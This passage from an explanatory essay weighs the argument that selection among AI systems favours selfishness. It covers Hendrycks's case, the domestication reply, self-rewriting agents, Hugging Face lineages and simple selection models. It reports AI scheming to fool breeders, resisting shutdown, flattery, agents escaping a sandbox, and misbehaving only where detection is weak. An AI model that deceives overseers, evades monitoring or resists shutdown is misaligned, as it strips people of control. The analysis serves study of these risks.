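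Step size also matters. When changes are small, selection can act on each one and keep the good ones, while a complete redesign can discard what earlier selection built up. Boudry and Friederich expect AI to develop largely through redesigns and large leaps, because engineers partly understand what they are changing. Fine-tuning is closer to the paradigm case of natural selection, since it usually adjusts existing weights by small amounts. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) includes step size in its model of AI evolution as a variant's "reach", the largest improvement possible in a single attempt.

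AI systems can also inherit traits from outside a single line of descent. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's answers, so behaviour passes between them even if they share no weights. In merging, someone combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, so the new model has several parents. Developers also copy techniques from their competitors' publications. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when innovations spread so freely across lineages.

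That conclusion is too strong for simple traits. Bacteria exchange genes across lineages and still evolve, and imitation can keep a reckless practice common even if firms pass it on unreliably. But free exchange does make it harder for one lineage to accumulate a set of features that depend on each other. It also lets a technique spread through the whole industry while the model it first appeared in disappears.

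Boudry and Friederich give most weight to whether intelligent agents direct the process. Such agents can steer variation by designing changes they expect to work, and selection by deciding which versions to keep. Steering selection has more influence on the outcome, because a breeder can reach a chosen result even from random mutations. Lewontin's conditions hold with or without such steering. AI development therefore counts as a form of natural selection, but this does not settle whether the surviving systems will be selfish or obedient.

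### Family trees on Hugging Face

The best evidence about inheritance among real models comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and publish modified versions of them. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected information on 1.86 million models there. They connected parents with children using a standard tag in which many developers name the model they started from. One family began with a language model from IBM and had 147 members across five generations. The IBM model had eighteen children, only two of which had children of their own. Some models in other families were almost 40 generations from the first model in their family.

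To measure resemblance, Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata as its DNA, using a short structured description that includes the model's licence, languages and task. They counted the terms in each description, gave more weight to rare ones, and calculated how closely pairs of models matched. They compared only fine-tuned models, leaving out merges, which would have given some models more than one parent.

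Members of the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which is not what random mutation would produce. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each child changes ten of them at random. Each child then shares 90 traits with the parent, but two siblings share only about 81 with each other. If the children all change the same ten traits in the same way, they share all 100 with each other and still only 90 with the parent. Laufer and colleagues concluded that changes on Hugging Face are frequent and strongly directed.

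Licences changed mostly in one direction. A child's licence differed from its parent's in about 15% of some 320,000 cases. The researchers found an order for the twenty most common licences in which 84% of the changes ran the same way, whereas random changes would run each way about equally often. Models generally moved from restrictive company licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, towards more permissive ones. Some of these changes may have broken the terms of the parent's licence. Models also shifted from supporting many languages towards English alone, and a parent's description page was on average about twice as long as its child's.

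Laufer and colleagues suggest that these drifts reflect pressures from the market or from developers' habits. Because the drifts are differences between parent models and their own children, they belong in the transmission term of the Price equation and are not evidence of selection. Showing selection for permissive licences would require evidence that models with such licences leave more descendants because of them.

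The metadata is also an imperfect substitute for DNA. It records what people and software wrote about a model, and a developer can change the licence without changing the model's weights. Sibling models may look alike partly because the same fine-tuning software filled in their descriptions. The study makes a good case that open models form lineages, but it did not measure whether models inherit traits such as honesty or obedience.

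### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some researchers have set up evolution on purpose. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a single coding agent and produces a growing archive of modified versions. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Zhang and colleagues' system tests changes instead of requiring a proof.

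Each cycle has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores have a better chance, but the chance falls with each working child an agent already has.
2. The parent examines records of its own performance on coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

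After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of making changes to existing software projects, compared with 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful inventions included more precise editing tools and a routine for making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

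These improvements were in the agent's code, because the underlying model's weights never changed. When the researchers ran the SWE-bench agent's improved code on another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, while the original code solved 19% on the same model. Code can therefore form a lineage separate from the model's, and its useful traits can persist when the model is replaced.

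The archive also keeps mediocre agents, so a lineage can get worse before it gets better. Performance fell twice along the lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder. When they had the original agent make every modification, gains came early and then tapered off.

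This is a clear case of variation, heredity and differential reproduction in AI, but the researchers chose the tests and the rule for picking parents, and the agents could not alter that rule. Each run took about two weeks in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the agents' access to other computers. Even for systems that copy themselves without permission, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say in *Reply to Boudry* that the copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

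The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor to this design, guides its search by scoring an agent's whole clade, so an unimpressive agent can score well if its descendants do. Another 2026 system, Hyperagents, also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

### A test for evolutionary loops

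A regulator would need some way to tell when an ordinary AI product has become an evolving population. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking the whole system around a model for five properties:

1. It can replicate or start new instances of itself autonomously.
2. Prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist and pass on to successors.
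3. Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
4. Some pressure selects among the variants, such as test scores, user engagement, sales or success at evading controls.
5. The system can act on its environment, for example through web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has the first four, but its sandbox restricts the fifth. A typical customer-service chatbot has fewer. Its owner may select among versions based on their sales, but the chatbot does not start new copies of itself or decide what they inherit.

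The properties also need to be linked, so that changes to an agent pass to its copies. An agent might rewrite its instructions every day and start hundreds of new instances, but if each instance begins with the original instructions, the changes never accumulate. Rana and Singh propose requiring developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, which would trace the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and merged models. An auditor could then see whether a trait had persisted and whether the versions that carried it had multiplied. Rana and Singh do not specify how much of each property should count as dangerous, and they have not tried the test on real deployments.

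### Humans and AI as one individual

Some evolutionary biologists think natural selection may come to act on humans and AI as a combined unit. Several times in the history of life, things that once reproduced separately have become parts of a larger individual. The cells of plants and animals, for example, descend from a partnership between two microbes, one of which became the mitochondria that supply the cell with energy. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that growing dependence between humans and AI could lead to a similar merger.

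The difficulty is that a pair has to reproduce as a pair. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that outside rules can make this happen, and illustrates the idea with an experiment in which his laboratory grew mixtures of red and green bacteria in 60 small wells. When the researchers chose at random which mixtures to transfer to fresh wells, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over after 35 rounds. When they transferred only the mixtures closest to half red and half green, both colours survived, even though the bacteria had no tendency to reproduce together until the transfers imposed one.

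Rainey suggests that a law could do the same for people. If every child had to receive an AI device with the contents of a parent's device copied onto it, human and device would pass on their traits together. Families whose devices helped them have more surviving children would become more common, and he expects humans and devices to grow more dependent on each other.

Selection would be very slow because it depends on human generations. At the rate Yudkowsky gives for a gene with a 3% advantage, a trait would take about 19,000 years to spread, assuming 25 years per generation. Companies would replace their software long before then, and an update sent to every device would erase much of what distinguished one family's AI from another's. Strong pressure from a government could speed up selection, but that would be selective breeding.

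In a later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes current language models as showing "persistence without descent", since developers keep retraining and updating them but the models do not reproduce independently. He still thinks they could change which humans thrive. His description fits a company's central chatbot better than the models on Hugging Face, which have many descendants, although people make the copies.

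Rainey and Hochberg present the merger as speculative, and Hochberg does not consider it necessarily threatening. In *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, a 2025 press statement from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, he notes that many earlier transitions cost the parts some autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. Rainey's later paper raises the less reassuring possibility that AI would be in charge, leaving humans in the position of mitochondria, which lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) adds that even if selection acted on humans and AI together, the combination would need further organisation before it counted as a single mind.

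Such a combination may be more likely to appear in companies than in families, because companies can multiply much faster. Rainey agrees with Gwern that businesses do not ordinarily reproduce, but thinks AI could change that. If a company stored its routines, training methods and knowledge in an AI system, someone could copy that system to a new site and hire people to work with it. The system might also reproduce some of the founder's judgement, which a restaurant chain's manual probably cannot. Rainey expects such businesses to tend to hire and keep people who comply with the system's routines and decisions.

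## The argument that selection makes AI systems selfish, and the domestication reply

AI systems can inherit traits from one another even though people still decide which systems to copy. Hendrycks argues that competition will push people to copy selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that AI systems are more like dogs than wolves, because humans breed them and most breeders want obedience.

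### Why Hendrycks expects selection among AI systems

Hendrycks expects many different AI systems rather than one dominant one, because buyers want different things. A company wants an agent that raises profits, an army wants one that helps with defence, and a private user wants an assistant that suits their habits. Several different systems working together also tend to give more accurate answers than one alone. He thinks adding humans to such a group might improve it at first, but not once AI systems are better than people at everything.

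He calls heredity "retention" and defines it broadly. Copying a model counts, as does adapting an old version, imitating a rival's system, or reusing the same training data and design. His example of differences in fitness is the web browser. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer for Google's Chrome, and Microsoft's replacement, Edge, now runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

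He says that the conditions hold, so the only open question is how intense the selection will be. It will be more intense if AI systems adapt quickly, vary widely and face hard competition. He stresses speed because selection depends on the number of generations, not years, and he imagines millions or billions of AI generations within a human lifetime. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), a short version of the case for *Time* magazine, he notes that fruit flies can evolve measurably in fewer than ten generations. Present systems are much slower than he imagines. The self-rewriting Darwin Gödel Machine needed roughly four hours per cycle.

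### The traits he counts as selfish

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others. For example, male lions often kill other males' cubs because the mothers are then ready to mate again sooner. The killers' genes would outcompete a gene that made lions care for every cub.

His main example for AI concerns the limits that users put on an agent. One company tells its agent never to break the law. Another tells its agent not to get caught, or to risk getting caught if the fines would be smaller than the profits. The second agent has all the first one's options, plus some illegal ones. It may rarely use them, but it will do better when lawbreaking is profitable, and companies will copy it.

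Other traits could spread without anyone asking for them. People who train AI systems reward answers that they believe are true, which can favour a system that tells them what they want to hear. A company that needs to cut a system will probably choose one that is easy to switch off over one tied into its daily operations. After many such decisions, the systems still running will tend to be the ones that are hard to remove. A system that says "ouch!" or imitates a dead relative may also last longer, because users become attached to it and object when someone tries to delete it.

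Hendrycks also counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves a worker unemployed, even if the system has no concept of a human. A power loom would also be selfish by this definition. Employers have long bought machines that save labour, so such a wide definition makes it easy to show that competition favours selfish AI, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming. The catastrophe he fears depends on narrower traits such as deception, resistance to being switched off and the pursuit of power.

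He accepts that selection does not always favour even those traits. An agent that hoards power may do worse than one that gives some up to create capable offspring, and elephants have evolved to be much smaller in places without predators. So any argument that selection will favour a particular dangerous trait in AI systems has to be based on the conditions those systems will face, not on the word "selfish".

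### Why altruism might not extend to humans

Natural selection has also produced vampire bats that feed hungry neighbours and ants that spend their lives serving a queen. Hendrycks therefore considers the main ways altruism and cooperation arise, and argues that they would lead AI systems to help each other rather than humans.

One reason animals cooperate is reciprocity. An animal may help another that is likely to return the favour, or help in public to earn a good reputation. Both depend on the other party having something to offer. People cooperate with other people but rarely with ravens, and he expects AI systems far more capable than humans to find little use for human help.

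Another mechanism is kin selection, which favours helping a relative if the relative's gain, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the sibling has to gain more than twice what the helper loses. Hendrycks states this inequality the wrong way round, but correcting it doesn't change his conclusion. Copies of one AI system are very closely related to each other but unrelated to humans. Hendrycks observes that humans are far more closely related to cows than to AI, and that nobody would want AI systems to treat people as people treat cows.

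Group selection fails for a similar reason. A mixed group of humans and AI systems would have to outcompete AI-only groups, which it could do only if the humans contributed something. Groups that cooperate internally can also be vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzee troops are.

Finally, very intelligent systems might work out that harming people is wrong. For this to protect anyone, there must be moral truths that reason can discover, those truths must be good for humans, and the systems must act on them. Hendrycks thinks it would be reckless to rely on all three. An AI system convinced that it should maximise pleasure might decide to replace humans with digital minds that use less energy. One that followed Kant might refuse to kill or deceive people but care little whether their lives went well.

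These arguments make it unlikely that AI systems that don't need humans would become kind to them through natural selection alone. The arguments are much weaker while humans control which systems are copied. When people choose which dogs to breed, a friendly dog can leave more descendants without being related to its owner or reasoning about ethics.

### Why a few careful developers would not be enough

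Hendrycks tells an optimistic story in which an imaginary laboratory, OpenMind, is the first to discover how to build human-level AI. Its researchers are trustworthy and remain so when they become powerful. They sell their system cheaply enough that nobody bothers to build a competing one. He considers this story highly improbable. If there are rivals, some will build less altruistic systems, and he expects those to outcompete the altruistic ones. One company's safe products would then protect people only as long as customers kept choosing them.

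In Hendrycks's article for *Time*, an imaginary chief executive lets an AI assistant draft emails, then gives it control of the inbox, and later lets it spend the company's money. The assistant makes no mistakes for months, so checking its work starts to look wasteful, and competitors that check less are pulling ahead. Eventually the chief executive runs the company largely in name only, though nobody decided to hand it over to the AI.

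The story explains why owners might stop supervising their systems, but it doesn't by itself show that the systems they copy will be selfish. An agent that deceives regulators to benefit its owner may well be worth buying, but one that deceives its owner usually isn't. Hendrycks's examples include both kinds of agent, and the case that selection favors them is much stronger for the first.

Hendrycks proposes several defences, which he hopes will cover each other's weaknesses. Some concern the objectives that developers train AI systems to pursue. A system could consult a simulated "moral parliament", in which delegates for different moral theories bargain and vote, with more delegates for the theories that people find more credible. But a system may pass a test without doing what the test was meant to ensure. Volkswagen, for example, installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during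 official tests, so regulators rewarded cars that did not run cleanly on the road.

Other defences work inside the system. Developers could add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks unacceptable actions, or build tools that inspect a system's internal workings for signs of deception. Hendrycks fears that selection would favour systems that get around these safeguards, including systems that sincerely but wrongly believe they behave well. Humans easily hold false beliefs about themselves. In one survey he cites, 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field.

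Hendrycks also proposes that governments regulate AI as they regulate aircraft and make treaties to ease the competition between them. He suggests that AI systems could form a "Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's term for a sovereign power, to restrain any member that tried to seize control. Such a coalition might instead turn against humans, and it would be useless if one member became stronger than all the others combined. Hendrycks advises against granting AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's power to withdraw dangerous systems.

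He writes that a Leviathan could "domesticate" other AI systems, and that safety research could help "cull" unsafe ones. So he agrees with his critics that selective breeding might work. They disagree about whether it is already working and whether it can continue under competition.

### Dogs and other bred animals

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses these conditions to show that selection will occur, then predicts its results from examples of blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. The conditions are minimal, and deliberate breeding also meets them. Lions evolved to kill cubs under blind selection, so they are a poor guide to AI systems that people breed.

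Dogs vary, they inherit their temperaments to some extent, and some have more puppies than others. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and people often kill a dog that attacks a human, or at least prevent it from breeding. This selection has been severe, yet it has produced docile animals. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, so the result of selection depends on what the breeder wants.

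On this account, an animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. Current AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, release and discontinue. This does not make them safe, since an army could breed an extremely lethal weapon and it would count as domesticated as long as humans decided which versions to copy.

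Boudry and Friederich say that competition between companies does not change the argument if customers and regulators reward safety, as they did in aviation and nuclear power. In a summary of their paper, Boudry extends this to rival states, saying that a government may want killer robots but has no use for ones that might kill their makers. Hendrycks describes a hypothetical war that partly answers this point. A country's leaders believe they will certainly lose unless they give their AI weapons more autonomy, and that doing so carries a 10% chance of losing control. They might accept the risk, though they would still prefer obedient weapons. The example is a reason to fear recklessness, which can be disastrous even without selection for disobedience.

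Boudry and Friederich also think it matters little that nobody fully understands how modern AI systems work, because people bred tame animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, by choosing those that behaved well. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry later objected that people will have to judge complex AI systems only by outward behaviour. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepted that this carries some risk but replied that breeders had always worked that way. The comparison is fair for the AI systems of a few years ago, but it becomes weaker as systems become able to recognise a test, because a dog cannot work out what its breeder is looking for.

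### Selfish genes and scheming machines

The biologist Richard Dawkins described genes as selfish because those that cause more copies of themselves to exist become more common. He did not mean that animals must be selfish. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic, but the genes behind its behaviour can spread because the other bees in the hive carry them too.

Boudry and Friederich apply this to the cocker spaniel. In Dawkins's sense, the spaniel's genes manipulate people into breeding more spaniels by giving the dogs floppy ears and soft fur. But this adds little to what we already knew from the breeders' preferences, and it does not make the dog more dangerous. Similarly, if an AI system's design spreads because the system is helpful, the design is "selfish", but the system may still do whatever its owner asks.

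Hendrycks sometimes uses "selfish" as Dawkins does. In an appendix, he calls the dying bee a "selfish information carrier" and says he often describes AI systems as selfish when they help other AI systems but not humans. This usage is consistent, but how such systems treat humans does not follow from the fact that their information spreads. It depends on whether spreading requires pleasing humans or evading them.

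A more difficult objection to the domestication reply is that an intelligent system might understand which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them, which AI researchers call scheming. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system of this kind would try to undermine its own domestication. But such a system is already selfish, so its scheming cannot explain how AI systems became selfish. For natural selection to explain that, they argue, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no convincing reason to expect this.

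The circularity objection works against the claim that selection creates scheming from nothing. It is weaker if the first selfish system arises another way, such as by accident during training. Selection would then only have to spread an existing trait, and hiding the trait would help it survive. Some harmful traits also don't need to build up gradually, since a simple fault such as a broken safety check can spread after a single change.

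The first selfish system could also arise through instrumental convergence, since a capable system has reason to protect itself whatever its goal. Boudry discusses this idea in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human Progress. He holds that people should not expect AI systems to have instincts for self-preservation unless people let those systems evolve by blind selection. This claim is much stronger than his joint paper with Friederich needs, and the paper's objection to Hendrycks's use of natural selection stands even if the claim is wrong.

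### The answer Hendrycks gave in advance

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding. In his appendix, he argues that the people who select AI systems usually have to choose what keeps them competitive rather than what they would like. If a company selects an AI system because it will beat a rival's, he thinks one may as well call this natural selection, and by that standard nearly all commercial AI development already counts.

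He adds that a developer who breeds selfishness out of an AI system may make it less fit, leaving room for someone else to sell a more selfish one. It may also be too late to remove a trait once people depend on the systems that have it. For example, nobody can now shut down the internet and replace it with the more secure design that many engineers would like.

He says a critic who dismisses natural selection would have to show either that it will not happen or that it will be weak. But selection could also be strong and favour obedience, as it did in dogs. Market pressure may be as relentless as he says, but its effect still depends on what customers buy. His point about dependence is harder to answer, because people could see that a system is misbehaving and still depend on it too much to remove it.

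### If AI systems reproduce without supervision

Boudry and Friederich accept much of Hendrycks's argument for cases where humans lose control of AI reproduction. Domestic animals that escape and breed freely become feral, and AI systems could do the same by copying themselves without supervision. If the copies varied and competed for computing power and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. They take an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a military "Robotic Park" where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners get to print their offspring.

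They doubt that escaped AI systems would evolve blindly for long. A system more intelligent than humans could design its own successors, and they see no reason it would rely on slow, wasteful trial and error instead.

This is plausible for a single system with no competitors, but foresight might not be enough when several systems compete. Hendrycks describes AI systems that can edit their own values. Those that choose to value anything besides their own spread, such as beauty or friendship, would tend to lose ground to those that value nothing else. He calls this "fitness convergence". Each system could plan its future intelligently while the population moved in a direction that few of them had chosen, much as competition can change an industry even when its firms plan carefully.

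The exchange has changed both critics' views. According to the summary of Boudry and Friederich's paper, Boudry now takes evolutionary dangers more seriously than he did before reading Hendrycks. Friederich worries less about evolution making AI systems selfish, though he still fears other disasters. Boudry has since supported a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. He has also suggested that people would need domesticated AI systems to hunt down feral ones, an idea close to Hendrycks's Leviathan.

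### What selection acts on during training

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, disputes the comparison with animals at an earlier step. His essay *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025), also titled *The Resource Frame*, starts from the principle that "what selects determines what survives". Biological evolution selects whole organisms, which either live to reproduce or do not. In machine learning, as Boudry quotes him, selection acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures—not whole systems facing survival pressures".

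Suppose researchers compare two training procedures and keep the one that produces better programmers. Traits that improve programming will tend to spread, but a desire to remain switched on will tend to spread only if it makes a model better at programming. Drexler also points out that one AI product may call on dozens of specialised models, each for a brief task, so the product may contain no lasting individual whose survival could be at stake.

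Boudry uses this to explain why he thinks language models only appear to deceive. A moth has misleading wing patterns because they helped its ancestors survive. He argues that when a language model successfully misleads a user, this doesn't affect how many copies of the model there will be, so the deception serves no interest of the model's own.

Drexler's point is a good reason to doubt that ordinary training gives AI systems a drive to survive. It is a weaker reason to doubt that harmful but profitable behaviour will spread after training, when companies and customers choose among whole products. Hendrycks gives the example of algorithms that recommend posts and videos. Platforms keep and refine the ones that hook users, and drop the ones that do not. Similarly, if a chatbot's flattery keeps people subscribing, its developer has a reason to keep the chatbot and the training procedure that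 produced it, whether or not the chatbot has a drive to survive.

Some readers of Boudry's essay replied by citing a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. One reader argued that a system can be dangerous without malice if it is very good at pursuing its task, and the incident supports that. But it would support Hendrycks's argument only if the agents' behaviour had become common because developers had copied earlier systems that behaved the same way.

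### A minimal model

Nearly all these arguments are made in words, without a formal model. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, and asked Hendrycks for a model of the kind that evolutionary biologists and economists use. He also asked how often bad incentives cause the kind of harm in Hendrycks's example, in which a Parisian dog received steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and then began pushing children in.

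People will copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and few people want a ruthless assistant. They can also use contracts from the economics of principal-agent problems, in which an employer who cannot watch an employee closely pays according to results. If AI systems care only about their average reward, not risk, such contracts might work perfectly. If the systems dislike risk, they would work less hard than their owners wanted but could still be worth employing. If they did no work, people would stop investing in them, which is also a form of selection.

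A very simple model can at least separate the disagreements. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Suppose an obedient AI system leaves one copy of itself per round on average, where a round might be a new product release or one revision of an agent. A self-serving variant gains b extra copies by misbehaving. With probability p, someone catches it, and it then loses c copies. On average it leaves

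1 + b − pc

copies per round, so it spreads at the obedient system's expense only if b is greater than pc.

Let b = 0.05 and c = 1, so that getting caught reduces the variant's copies by as many as an obedient system would normally leave. If p = 0.1, the variant leaves 0.95 copies per round and declines. If p = 0.02, it leaves 1.03 and spreads. It spreads only if the chance of detection is below 5%. At p = 0.02, a variant that starts as 1% of the population would make up half of it after about 155 rounds. That would take about 155 years if each round were a yearly product release, but only about four weeks if each were a four-hour revision cycle like the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

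Cowen's assumption about pleasing people concerns b. If customers dislike ruthless assistants, b is negative, and the self-serving variant declines even if nobody catches it. Hendrycks expects b to be positive because an agent with weaker constraints has more ways to succeed. Both could be right about different kinds of misbehaviour, since cheating outsiders can make an agent more attractive to its owner, while cheating the owner makes it less attractive once the owner finds out. Drexler's objection also concerns b. If misbehaviour has no effect on which systems people copy, b is zero, and any chance of punishment makes the variant decline.

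Boudry and Friederich's dogs are an example of high c, since a dog that bites may have no more puppies. Hendrycks thinks c will often be small, because a fine is less than the profit from breaking the law or because people depend too heavily on a system to withdraw it. If c falls to 0.3 because a misbehaving system also runs a power grid, the variant spreads even if the chance of detection is 10%, since pc is 0.03.

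Both c and p can also differ between developers. A careful company may eliminate the variant from its own products while a careless one lets it spread. Whether the variant becomes common overall depends on which company gains customers, so the claim that a few safe developers would not be enough needs evidence about the market as well as about AI.

The model does not cover where the first self-serving variant comes from, which is the subject of the dispute over scheming. It also assumes perfect heredity. If retraining removed the trait from 5% of the variant's copies in each round, the variant would decline even at p = 0.02, because each copy would leave 1.03 copies on average, of which only about 0.98 would still have the trait.

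The disagreement over opaque and deceptive systems is about p, the chance of detection, and its average can mislead. Hendrycks argues that thousands of generations of punishment have failed to eliminate aggression and deceit in humans because many people misbehave only when they expect to get away with it. Suppose the chance of detection is 10% in half of all situations and 2% in the other half, with b and c still at 0.05 and 1. A variant that always misbehaves has an average detection chance of 6% and declines. A variant that misbehaves only in the poorly watched half gains 0.05 there and loses 0.02, an average advantage of 0.015 across all situations, so it spreads. To stop it, developers would have to raise the chance of detection above 5% in every situation where misbehaviour brings a gain of 0.05.

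## How selection by developers can favour unwanted traits

Misbehaviour gets harder to catch if the systems being inspected keep getting more capable. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object to the comparison with dogs for this reason. *Evolvable AI* uses the term "breeder scenario" for cases where humans decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. One example is the AutoML-Zero project, in which short programs made of basic mathematical operations evolved until they rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning. According to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, an article in The Brighter Side of News, the three consider breeding less likely to end in catastrophe than evolution among AI systems that copy themselves without human control. But they think breeding could still go wrong.

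### Breeding for intelligence

Farmers bred cows for milk and beet for sugar, traits that don't help either species escape human control. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes a warning from Müller and colleagues that this means "closing the very gap that enables human control". A diagram from the paper by Müller and colleagues, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research published with its press release, contrasts selection for traits unrelated to controllability with selection for benchmark scores, which may be related to it.

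Boudry replies that programmers have spent decades selecting chess computers for playing strength. The programs now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. In his view, greater ability does not bring a desire to dominate.

The chess example is good evidence that ability can grow without any such desire. It is weaker evidence about control, because skill at chess is useless for anything else. An agent that is good at finding flaws in software could use the same skill to break out of a sandbox. If it stays only because it has no inclination to leave, its owners depend more on that lack of inclination as its skills improve.

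Müller and colleagues also argue that developers aren't alone in selecting the traits of AI systems. A company may select for docility, but platforms that use its models may then select for engagement or for evading filters, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers. Boudry accepts this but does not consider it blind selection. Thousands of farmers and dog owners also made their own breeding decisions, and he thinks such variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will end up selfish. His argument holds for traits that some users value and others don't. But hospitals, banks and armies all want capable systems, so any trait that tends to accompany capability could become more common in all the systems they use.

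### How selection on one trait moves another

Evolutionary biologists call a change in a trait that nobody selected a correlated response. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, explained how to separate such responses from the effects of direct selection. The standard equation for the result is

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ is a list of the changes in the average of each trait over one generation. β lists the strength of direct selection on each trait, meaning how much relative fitness rises with that trait when the others stay the same. G is a table of heritable variation. It contains the amount of heritable variation in each trait and, for each pair of traits, how far their heritable variations go together. With two traits, the equation becomes

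Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz̄₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Suppose trait 1 is an AI system's skill at programming and trait 2 is its skill at recognising when someone is testing it. The numbers here are invented. Let G₁₁ and G₂₂ both be 1 and G₁₂ be 0.6, so that systems that program better tend to be better at spotting tests. Developers select only for programming, with β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0. In one generation, programming skill rises by 0.5 and test-spotting also rises, by 0.3. If G₁₂ were zero, as it may roughly be for a cow's milk yield and its ability to escape, trait 2 would not change.

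Suppose the developers notice and start to select against test-spotting, with β₂ = −0.2. Test-spotting still rises, by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 per generation. To stop the rise they need β₂ = −0.3, which cuts the gain in programming by more than a third, from 0.5 to 0.32. Müller and colleagues refer to a trade-off of this kind between usefulness and controllability, and a company with impatient customers may choose faster progress in programming over stopping the rise in test-spotting.

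G₁₂ could also be negative. If systems that follow instructions carefully tend to write better code, selection for programming would make the population more obedient. The equation assumes that successors inherit their traits without a systematic bias, and it can predict many generations ahead only if G stays roughly constant, but engineers can change G by redesigning a model. The case for worrying about the breeder scenario therefore depends on measurements of which traits go together in AI systems.

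### Breeding foxes for tameness

Dogs are an imperfect test of what breeding can do, because nobody recorded how they became tame. Lord, Larson and colleagues argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (2025) that human control was only one of the relationships that produced domestic species. A better test began in Siberia in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to breed tame foxes from animals raised for fur. Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the project from the start and later ran it, described its first 40 years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

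The project started with 30 male and 100 female foxes. Experimenters tested each pup regularly from the age of one month by offering it food while trying to stroke it. When the foxes were seven or eight months old, the researchers scored them for tameness and chose the parents of the next generation. They usually let no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. They did not train the foxes and kept human contact brief, so that any increase in tameness would come from inheritance.

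In the sixth generation, the researchers had to add a top grade for fox pups that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. These made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70 to 80% by the time Trut wrote. This supports Boudry and Friederich's claim that breeding can make animals docile. But the researchers selected only for tameness, and no AI company could do that and stay in business.

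Other traits changed along with tameness. After twelve generations, stress hormone levels in the foxes' blood had fallen to a little more than half those of ordinary farmed foxes, and litters grew by about one pup. A white patch on the head appeared in about 12% of the tame foxes but fewer than 1% of the others. Floppy ears, the best-known side effect, were rare in both groups, appearing in 0.23% of the tame foxes and 0.17% of the others.

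Some of these side effects may not have come from selection for tameness. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the nineteenth century. Those farms already had friendly foxes and foxes with white markings. In such a small breeding population, a trait carried by a few founders could have become common by chance. The fall in stress hormones is more convincing as a side effect of selection for tameness, because these hormones are part of an animal's reaction to a threat.

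### A market that stopped rewarding accuracy

An experiment with language models shows a correlated response more clearly. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of twenty agents that did long multiplications and subtractions. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

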